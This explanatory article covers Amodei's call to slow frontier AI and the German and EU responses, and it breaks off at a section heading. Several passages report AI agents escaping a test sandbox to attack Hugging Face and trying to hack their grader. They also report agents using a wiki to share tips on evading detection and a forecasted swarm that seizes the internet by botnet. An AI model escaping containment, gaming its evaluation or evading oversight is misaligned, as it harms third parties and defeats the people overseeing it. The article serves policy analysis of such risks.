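# How Germany and the European Commission answered the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI, September 2026

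## What was said in September 2026, and by whom

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to let outsiders check their safety work. On Monday 14 September a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry replied that halting development was not a viable option for Europe, and that effective oversight would need the United States and China. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission (the EU's executive), said the same day that companies must prove their services safe for citizens if they want to operate in the EU. On Wednesday 16 September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, used Amodei's phrase in her yearly State of the Union address, calling for Europe to "pace the frontier" (Soares and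 Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, 2026).

### The terms

An AI model is the trained program that generates the responses in a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model loses the label once newer ones can do more. People in the field call the companies that build frontier models frontier labs.

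An AI agent is a model that someone has given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, and that works through many steps without a person choosing each one. Agents come up so often in the September statements because, while a chatbot's mistake produces bad text, an agent's mistake can change something on a real computer, possibly someone else's.

Evaluators measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network, and check whether a company follows its own safety rules. Labs do much of this work themselves. Amodei wants outside evaluators, such as METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, to have lasting, employee-like access inside each frontier company. He calls them "embedded evaluators". He uses "pacing" to mean a slower rate of improvement, and says explicitly that it does not mean halting the training of models.

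Digital sovereignty is the loosest of these terms. Here it means Europe's ability to build, run and control the digital technology it depends on. Europe can have more or less of this ability, and European politicians use the phrase for quite different things. Soares and Jahangir describe the Commission's "technological sovereignty package" as covering chips, cloud and AI infrastructure, open-source software and the use of AI in areas such as energy. Someone who says a policy strengthens Europe's digital sovereignty may mean any or all of these.

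### The events behind the essay

Amodei said he wrote when he did because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because of an event that summer that he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident.

Hugging Face runs an online hub where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI said that its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and attacked real systems. The intruder reached internal credentials at Hugging Face, whose staff later reconstructed more than 17,000 of its actions, as Free Press Journal's *What Happened In The Hugging Face Data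 Breach* recounts. Hugging Face revoked the compromised keys and on 21 July was still investigating whether data had leaked, according to Darth Sahara's *ИИ-агент атаковал Hugging Face* (2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), alongside a separate investigation by METR. Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. This assessment deserves some trust because his argument rests on the incident, which gave him reason to make it sound worse.

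The meaning of the incident is more open to dispute. Many headlines said that the agent had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word when Stokel-Walker (2026) interviewed him for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*: the agent had a task and did it, and "its way out of it was to cheat, basically". Amodei gives a darker description, of a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Woodward spoke on 22 July, five weeks before OpenAI and METR published their investigations. The two men are also making different points. Woodward is rejecting the idea that the software rebelled or turned malicious, while Amodei worries that more capable agents with similar behaviour could do catastrophic damage,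 whether or not that idea is right.

Nor was OpenAI alone. Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Before the Monday on which Germany and the Commission responded, Anthropic revealed that people were using its models for cyberattacks, propaganda campaigns and dangerous biological research, and two of its employees warned that AI threatens humanity. Euronews' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls on AI companies to slow down* (2026) puts the disclosure days before Amodei's essay. The employees' warning appears in a 14 September story by the Danish news agency Ritzau, B.T.'s *Tyskland tror ikke på begrænsning af kunstig intelligens* (2026). The story mentions it in one sentence, without naming the employees or giving a date, and then presents Amodei's call as a consequence of it. That link is doubtful, because Amodei's essay gives two other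 reasons. The warning does show that Amodei was not the only person at Anthropic who was alarmed.

### What each speaker can do

Within any limits his board and investors set, Amodei can decide how fast Anthropic trains and releases its models and who may inspect them. He commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators now, without waiting for its competitors. He cannot make these decisions for OpenAI, Google or any developer in China. The rest of his plan depends first on the other companies in democratic countries and then on governments, which he asks to require Anthropic's competitors to match its first step. Anthropic can also drop its own voluntary commitment unless a government writes it into law.

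Karsten Wildberger heads Germany's digital ministry, formally the Federal Ministry for Digital Transformation and Government Modernisation. Euronews' *Wildberger discusses Europe's AI race with the US and China* (2026) introduces him as Germany's digitalisation minister. The ministry drafts digital policy and argues for it in cabinet. It influences EU law through the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 member states amend and adopt laws together with the European Parliament. Most laws pass the Council if 55 per cent of the states vote for them and those states hold at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany has a little under a fifth of that population, more than any other member, but it can't block a law alone because a blocking minority normally takes at least four states. It also has no authority over what an American company trains in the United States. The ministry's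 opinion of a slowdown therefore mainly affects what Germany will fund and what it will support or oppose in Brussels.

The Commission has more direct power over the labs. It proposes EU laws, which the Parliament and the Council then decide on. Through its AI Office, it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include frontier models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

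The Commission had used these new powers for the first time in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the companies. The Commission had therefore already started asking labs about their safety practices when Regnier made his remark about proof.

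### How much the statements weigh

Both of Monday's answers came from spokespeople. A spokesperson states the position an institution is ready to defend that day, and journalists and members of parliament can later quote it to the minister or commissioner. Officials therefore choose the words with care, which makes them decent evidence of which way the institution leans. But they have no legal effect, and neither statement opened an investigation or settled how Germany would vote on anything. The essay came out on a Saturday and the answers on the Monday, so both spokespeople were probably restating positions their institutions already held, with a sentence or two adapted to the news.

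There is also little public record of what they said. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*, a Reuters story that its editors marked as still developing, paraphrases Regnier's answer in one sentence. Conclusions that depend on his exact wording would therefore be unreliable.

The German answer is reported in more detail and with a direct quotation. The fullest version is 凤凰网's *德国数字部：停止AI发展对欧洲不可行 有效监管需中美参与* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. The shorter story in B.T. also goes back to Reuters, so the two count as one source. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, published a report from Berlin, *Almanya yapay zeka denetimine ABD ve Çin'in katılmasını istedi*. In all three, the spokesperson rules out a halt to development and ties Europe's digital sovereignty to further work on AI. The accounts differ over the G7, the group of seven large democracies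 that includes the United States but not China. 凤凰网 reports that the German government is already raising AI oversight there, while Anadolu Ajansı reports that it will. Translation could easily have produced this small discrepancy, but the reports leave unclear whether Berlin had started work on the matter or had only promised to.

Von der Leyen's speech carries more weight than either because she heads the Commission and was reading a prepared text on the occasion the EU sets aside for announcing priorities. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), describes the address, her sixth, as a review of the past year, an outline of the next, and a tool for holding the Commission accountable to Parliament. It goes back to a 2010 agreement between Parliament and Commission and isn't required by the EU treaties, whereas the American State of the Union address is based on the US Constitution.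 The speech doesn't change any law, but it puts promises on record, and the Commission published a list of them the same day.

On pacing, those promises committed the Commission to fairly little. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring the main frontier labs together to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. Von der Leyen also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Still, Regnier's reported answer on the Monday gave no view on whether the labs should slow down, and two days later von der Leyen had taken a side. Where the two differ in emphasis, her statement is the better guide to the Commission's position.

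## Amodei's proposal to slow the most advanced AI models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that the work of preventing disasters has time to keep up. He thinks progress would still seem fast. He wants powerful AI soon, and hopes it will bring cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

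### His two reasons

Building a new model takes extensive programming and many experiments, and current models can do a growing share of both. Each better model they help build can do more of the work on the next, so each round may go faster than the last. Amodei and others in the field call this recursive self-improvement. He writes that it has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. If it is left unchecked, the pace of progress could exceed people's ability to understand and control the models.

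Outsiders can hardly judge how far AI labs have automated their own research. In June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But research also involves choosing what to try and waiting for computers to run it, so a lab can automate most of its coding without making discoveries five times as fast. In October METR examined non-public data at Anthropic. Much of this confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it.

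Amodei's second reason is the Hugging Face incident. He is alarmed less by the damage than by how the agents behaved, which he attributes to misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that depart from what the developers intended. He argues that a more skilled swarm with the same misalignment could have been catastrophic. He fears that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

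For that to happen, the agents' skills would have to keep growing quickly and their behaviour would have to stay about as bad as it was in July. There is decent evidence that the bad behaviour wasn't a one-off. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier episode in which OpenAI's agents took over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits and used it to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, news of agents acting outside their instructions had been coming out every week or two since late August. None of these cases shows whether agents could hold on to millions of computers while the world's security teams tried to remove them, so that part of the forecast is Amodei's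 own judgement.

### Why now and not in 2023

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. He writes that studying them to learn how to control their successors would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

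The models of 2026 do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can observe the misbehaviour and test remedies. In an essay on AI policy that June, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable within a few months. He now believes that researchers spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how society should use AI.

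Amodei's argument is a good one about laboratory research, but it leaves out what governments could have done with the time in 2023, such as writing laws, training inspectors and working out how to check what a lab is doing. None of that required a model capable of deceit. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since someone in 2028 could say that the 2026 models were too primitive to learn much from, as Amodei says of the 2023 ones. He would presumably reply that the extra time has to come before the critical level, and that by 2028 it may be too late. But somebody has to judge how close that level is, and people at the labs disagree about it.

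Under pacing, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei (2026) rejected a halt more bluntly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel he published on 30 November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. According to Axios, Anthropic had in June become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism. That call is consistent with his opposition to a pause only if the mechanism is to be built and kept in reserve.

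### Three steps, and who has to take them

In the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier company would host embedded evaluators. A company can do this voluntarily, as Anthropic has, but Amodei wants governments to require it of the others. He calls embedded evaluation the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, since a lab's competitors have little reason to trust it.

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Doing this on their own could breach competition (antitrust) law, because a court might treat a deal between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to release better models more slowly as a cartel. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei therefore asks the US government either to mediate such talks or to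 permit them within narrow limits. She also notes that EU law already requires much of what he describes.

Governments have to take the third step. The United States and other democracies would look for common rules with authoritarian governments, starting where every side stands to gain. Nolan's example is a ban on AI-assisted work on biological weapons. Amodei says the democracies should do this only "to the extent this is possible" and should take seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

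Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. But the later steps do require more parties to agree. Anthropic could take the first step on its own, while the third requires the Chinese government's agreement.

### What embedded evaluators see, do and publish

Under the September plan, evaluators check whether a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models. They examine the training process as well as the finished product. The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for examining both. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported in July that one of the models involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An evaluator who tested only public products would never have seen it. Amodei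 does not describe any power for evaluators to stop a training run or block a release.

Anthropic put the plan into practice a month later. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The team has six people, according to Сизов, with company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

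METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, communications with lawyers and details of how it designs its models. METR may then say publicly that Anthropic removed something and whether METR thinks the removal was justified. These terms give METR slightly less freedom than the September promise, which Nolan summarised as a right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

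The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, and it was able to publish that unfavorable finding.

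The companion assessment is less reassuring. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the post. That is much broader than the categories announced in October, though the assessment may have had separate terms. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers outside Anthropic therefore have to take most of METR's reasons on trust. This is better than having only Anthropic's word, but well short of evidence that another expert could check.

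Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Amodei models this arrangement on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its employees. Supervisors based in the building can see how people work on an ordinary day, rather than only what the bank prepares for an annual inspection, and can hear about problems before anyone writes them up. The comparison explains well why permanent access is useful, but it also gave Amodei's critics grounds for criticism.

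### The July letter and the endorsements

By September the idea of pacing already had support inside the labs. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies had published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short letter that drew more than 1,200 signatures by the next day and 1,386 in total. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg and Ilya Sutskever, head of the start-up Safe Superintelligence. The letter warns that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow beyond what anyone can understand or control. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

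Its signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself. They turned to government because of what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground, so each keeps going even if all would prefer to slow down.

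The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, later separated the letter into three claims. They were that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that building an option to pace AI development is a good way to deal with those risks. One can accept the first two and doubt the third. Sutskever signed, but added in a personal comment that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation can make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved. In his September essay, Amodei did something close to what Schulman had asked for. He also went further than the letter, because he wanted the slowdown itself and no longer just the tools for one.

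At the end of July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. The day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman posted that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, responded favourably too, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). In Washington, Congressman Josh Gottheimer had backed the staff letter over the summer and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

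These endorsements differ a lot in value. Altman's promise about evaluators is specific enough that people can check whether he keeps it, but agreeing that the industry should "pace the frontier" doesn't commit a chief executive to anything until someone says how much slower to go.

Some people at Anthropic thought the company was doing far too little. A few days before the essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon and Hubinger are probably the two employees in the Danish wire story.

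### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, published his reply five days after the essay. He accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei is sincere, but he objects to letting the industry write its own rules. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. In a note to his newsletter readers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes more generally that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

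Karpf's strongest criticism concerns the evaluators. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and they are backed by the threat of heavy fines, whereas METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic let it in. Karpf also asks who pays the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that if they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a stake in the company. The arrangement reminds him of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

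Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Even in September, Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and said that some forms of coordination would need government support. The charge is much harder to support after the November sequel, in which he outlines a federal law with five parts. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and govern the pace of frontier development as a whole.

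Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with it to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he finds Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". A company that wanted only light rules it had written itself would be unlikely to ask to remain subject to lawsuits and stricter state laws.

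A law along these lines would address part of Karpf's argument. Evaluators would no longer need Anthropic's permission, and a company that obstructed them would be breaking the law. But it might not solve the problem of money. Karpf draws a comparison with Enron and blames such failures on a lack of government enforcement, but American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited. Andersen, the auditor Enron paid, failed anyway. The law's drafters would therefore also have to decide who pays the evaluators and whether they may later work for the company they inspected. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't address the gap in pay.

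Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals tend to suit Anthropic also applies to the sequel, at least in part, because Anthropic already does some version of several things on its list. Whether slowing down protects the companies that are ahead is a bigger question, and it matters a great deal to Europe.

The speed limit Amodei proposes would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. Shares move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to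 ruin the company.

Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days left the mathematician Olle Häggström close to speechless. After the first essay, he had compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said that Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the driver ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude lie between the take-off of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Anthropic's voluntary waits would then total twelve weeks, and the legal waits would total twelve to eighteen months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because a lab can keep using its previous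 model for research while it waits.

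## Germany's case for continuing AI development

In a brief reply to Amodei, a spokesperson for Germany's digital ministry said that the ministry did not see halting development as a viable option for Europe, and that strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty would take more AI development and innovation. According to 凤凰网, the spokesperson added that the ministry was watching AI worldwide very closely and took the leading developers' public warnings seriously. The spokesperson said AI systems that can break out of a test environment and enter other systems autonomously would be a "wholly new threat scenario" and would require new policy. The reply also addressed international oversight.

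Most headlines lead with the refusal, but Teraz.sk's *Berlín berie vážne varovania amerických vývojárov umelej inteligencie* (2026), a story from the Slovak news agency TASR, leads with Berlin taking the American developers' warnings seriously. In that story, the spokesperson called the threats from AI a "paradigm change" to which the government had responded. In 凤凰网's account, the new policy is still to come and has no content yet. Both may be right, since the government could have acted already and be planning more.

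The conditional in "would be a wholly new threat" is odd, because OpenAI's agents had done this in July, and the minister, Karsten Wildberger, had spoken of the escape as a fact that month. A translator may have introduced the conditional.

### The argument and what it leaves out

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the ministry's case runs like this:

1. Europe needs more digital sovereignty.
2. To get it, Europe has to develop more AI and innovate more.
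3. A halt to development would prevent that.
4. A halt is therefore not a viable option for Europe.

The spokesperson did not state the need for sovereignty or the effect of a halt, presumably because hardly anyone in German politics would dispute either. The conclusion follows from these two premises and the claim that sovereignty takes more development. That claim is more open to dispute, because it depends on what sovereignty means. A country that only wants to run capable models on its own servers can largely do so with models that others have published and enough data centres, while one that wants its own frontier model has to do far more.

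This is a good argument against a halt, but Amodei had asked for pacing, not a halt. To use it against pacing, the ministry would have to show that Europe would develop less AI if the frontier companies improved their models more slowly. That could be true, because rules written for the leading companies may end up binding smaller ones too, and European firms that build products on American models would have to wait longer for better ones. It could also be false, because the companies Amodei mainly wants to slow down aren't European, and European developers could catch up with them more easily if they slowed down. The reported statement contains no argument either way.

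The ministry's argument also does not address Amodei's main reason for slowing down, which is that safety work needs time to catch up. The ministry agrees with much of what he says about the danger, which makes its position harder to defend. If escaped agents are a wholly new threat, somebody has to work out how to contain them, and they may not have time to at the present pace of development. The ministry's best reply would probably be that a slowdown in Europe would buy the world very little time, since hardly any of the most advanced work happens there. That would be a strong answer to a call for Europe to stop, but a weaker one to Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down together.

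The accounts of what the spokesperson said include no reply to the other half of the CEO's appeal, embedded evaluators. Germany could have supported this half more easily, because a European developer can keep building AI while evaluators work in its offices. The sovereignty argument therefore gives no reason to refuse them.

### Halting, throttling or limiting

Whether the ministry misread Amodei or chose to answer an easier question depends partly on its exact words. A German news-agency report, *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* (2026), includes a little of the original wording. It describes the government as sceptical of a push by leading American AI companies to "drosseln" research and development, a verb that means to throttle and doesn't imply stopping. The spokesperson's quoted sentence begins "Das sehen wir für Europa" ("We see that, for Europe") and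 goes on to a negation.

The German sentence begins with a pronoun, and much depends on what it refers to. The accounts in other languages use a noun instead.

| Account | What the developers had called for | What Germany turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 凤凰网, after Reuters | Safeguards, and a slower rise in what models can do | Halting development |
| B.T., after Reuters | Limits on AI, and less speed | Limiting development in the headline and opening; halting it in the quotation |
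| Anadolu Ajansı, from Berlin | A "slowdown" | Halting the work, contrasted with the benefits of developing further |
| *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa* | Throttling research and development | "That" |

If "that" referred to the throttling in the previous sentence, the ministry rejected a slowdown, and the foreign agencies changed its answer into a rejection of a halt. But German speakers also use "das" to refer back to a phrase they have just said, as in "Stopping development, that's not something we see as viable." If the spokesperson used it that way, the spokesperson did speak of a halt, and the German agency replaced the beginning of the sentence with its own summary.

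The second explanation is somewhat more likely. Reuters evidently had "halting" inside the quotation marks, since both the Chinese and Danish versions do, even though the Danish headline is about limits. Anadolu Ajansı, which doesn't credit Reuters, has the same word. Its report also contrasts the long work of building up sovereignty with "a short-term pause", which is consistent with the spokesperson having some kind of stop in mind.

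Even so, the ministry's sentence can be read in several ways. If "halting" means a complete stop, the sentence doesn't address speed, and the ministry and Amodei agree. If it means any deliberate slowing, they disagree, though the ministry has given no argument that applies to his proposal. The words "for Europe" could also mean that Europe won't hold back its own developers whatever the Americans do. A government could take that position and still welcome a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI.

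The context favours the looser meaning. Anadolu Ajansı describes the answer as a response to calls for a slowdown, and when an official responds to such a call by saying a halt isn't viable, people can be expected to hear a no. A careful summary would be that Germany ruled out a halt and sounded sceptical about slowing down. "Germany rejects Amodei's plan" would overstate the answer.

The ministry can't easily blame the newspapers for the mismatch. ntv's *Anthropic-Chef fordert langsameres Entwicklungstempo* (2026), published on the Sunday, correctly reported that Amodei wanted a slower pace. On the Monday, the Science Media Center, which supplies German journalists with expert comment, asked nine researchers about the call under a heading about slower AI research. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) favoured regulation and evaluation and considered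 the risks real but hard to measure.

There had been more confusion in June, however, over Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism. The headline of ntv's *US-Konzern Anthropic plädiert für weltweite Pause bei KI-Entwicklung* (2026) refers to a worldwide pause, while the summary beneath it refers to a proposal to slow down frontier research. Officials who remembered the June story could well have assumed that the September call was also for a pause. They may instead have found a halt easier to argue against, and the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

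### What the ministry had been saying since March

The spokesperson's position was at least six months old. On 20 March Wildberger brought a bill to the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, to name the German authorities that would supervise the AI Act. *Zur Durchführung der EU-Verordnung über KI* (Wildberger, 2026) opens with a young founder from Munich whose AI made production processes up to 20 per cent more efficient. Her first customer was a US company because, he said, the legal framework there was faster and the product was easier to put to use.

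Six months before Amodei asked the industry to pace itself, the German minister concluded that Germany had to build its own AI as well as buy and use it. He warned that if Germany tried to regulate away every risk in advance, others would set the standards. He wanted Europe to set the pace, and said the question was whether Germany and Europe would be "Taktgeber" (pacesetters) or be driven along by others.

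Wildberger also called safety "unser Burggraben" (our moat) and denied that it was a brake. He meant that buyers in hospitals, public offices and factories will prefer products they can trust, so a country known for trustworthy AI has an advantage its competitors can't easily copy. This is plausible for diagnostic software but less so for frontier models, because safety work can delay a frontier lab, which is why a slower pace would require an agreement.

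The worries he mentioned in March were also different. He said that AI would change the labour market and that children might let chatbots think for them. He did not mention agents that escape from a test and attack other companies.

Even so, he did not oppose the AI Act. He said that well-made EU rules could be an advantage for business, and promised companies clear contacts at regulators they already knew, with no new "super-authority" for AI. At the same time, the government was pressing Brussels to change the act through the AI omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify it. The *Stellungnahme zu der Entschließung des Bundesrates*, the federal government's reply to a resolution from the chamber of the German states, says that Berlin wants real simplification without lowering the act's level of protection. Whether both are possible depends on which duties are removed, and companies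 and consumer groups will rarely agree on which duties protect people.

Thomas Jarzombek signed that reply. He is the parliamentary state secretary at the digital ministry, a member of parliament who serves as the minister's deputy.

The Hugging Face incident gave Wildberger another reason to call for greater European self-sufficiency in AI. On 30 July he told Reuters that it showed the need for this and for stronger safeguards. He urged Europe to build its own AI industry faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). The September statement contains the same two points, so the spokesperson probably relied mostly on Wildberger's earlier position.

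The escape from a test environment directly supports the case for safeguards, but it supports self-sufficiency less directly. An agent from a European lab could escape too, and an American agent can attack a server in Frankfurt even if Europe builds its own models. A European industry would help in other ways, because European authorities could inspect labs in their own jurisdiction and European security teams would have capable defensive models that no foreign company could switch off. These are decent reasons for self-sufficiency, but they concern who controls the technology and don't address whether anyone can control it, which is the main issue an escape raises.

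Wildberger and Amodei disagree most clearly over how to respond to the incident, more so than over the word "halt". Amodei concluded that the companies building such agents should slow down, while Wildberger concluded that Europe should quickly build more of them.

### Jarzombek's complaint about regulation

The day after the ministry's statement, newspapers reported blunter remarks by Jarzombek. He told the public radio station WDR 5 that Europe had concentrated too much on regulating AI and must also use the technology's potential. He said the United States and China were evidently the players in the current debate about AI's dangers. Europe had no models that powerful, he said, and was therefore "irgendwas zwischen Moderator und Spielfeld" (something between the moderator and the playing field). The quotation comes from *Staatssekretär*, a story by the German news agency dpa in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

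Jarzombek said that the EU's AI Act had created very complicated rules and that these hadn't brought AI developers to Europe. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because few safety laws attract companies and dpa did not report him saying that the act had driven any away.

He then said large European companies had failed to invest enough in European data centres, which he considered important for sovereignty. He argued that the EU's programme for "gigafactories", very large computing sites for AI, would not be enough because whatever the state does is complicated and slow. He wanted industry to place orders so that Deutsche Telekom and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, would build the data centres Germany and Europe need. Schwarz had recently announced one near Rostock costing billions.

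If Jarzombek is right, much of Europe's problem is a shortage of customers for European computing. Slower progress at Anthropic wouldn't obviously make that shortage worse. It might make some buyers less eager, or give Telekom and Schwarz time to finish building before the next generation of models needs more computing capacity. His remarks support the ministry's claim that Europe needs to develop more, but they are much weaker evidence that a slowdown would hinder that.

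On 17 September, the day after von der Leyen's speech, he was more cautious. He dampened hopes of simple solutions to the dangers of AI, according to *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026), a press release from the Berlin public broadcaster rbb.

### Merz and Wildberger at the November summit

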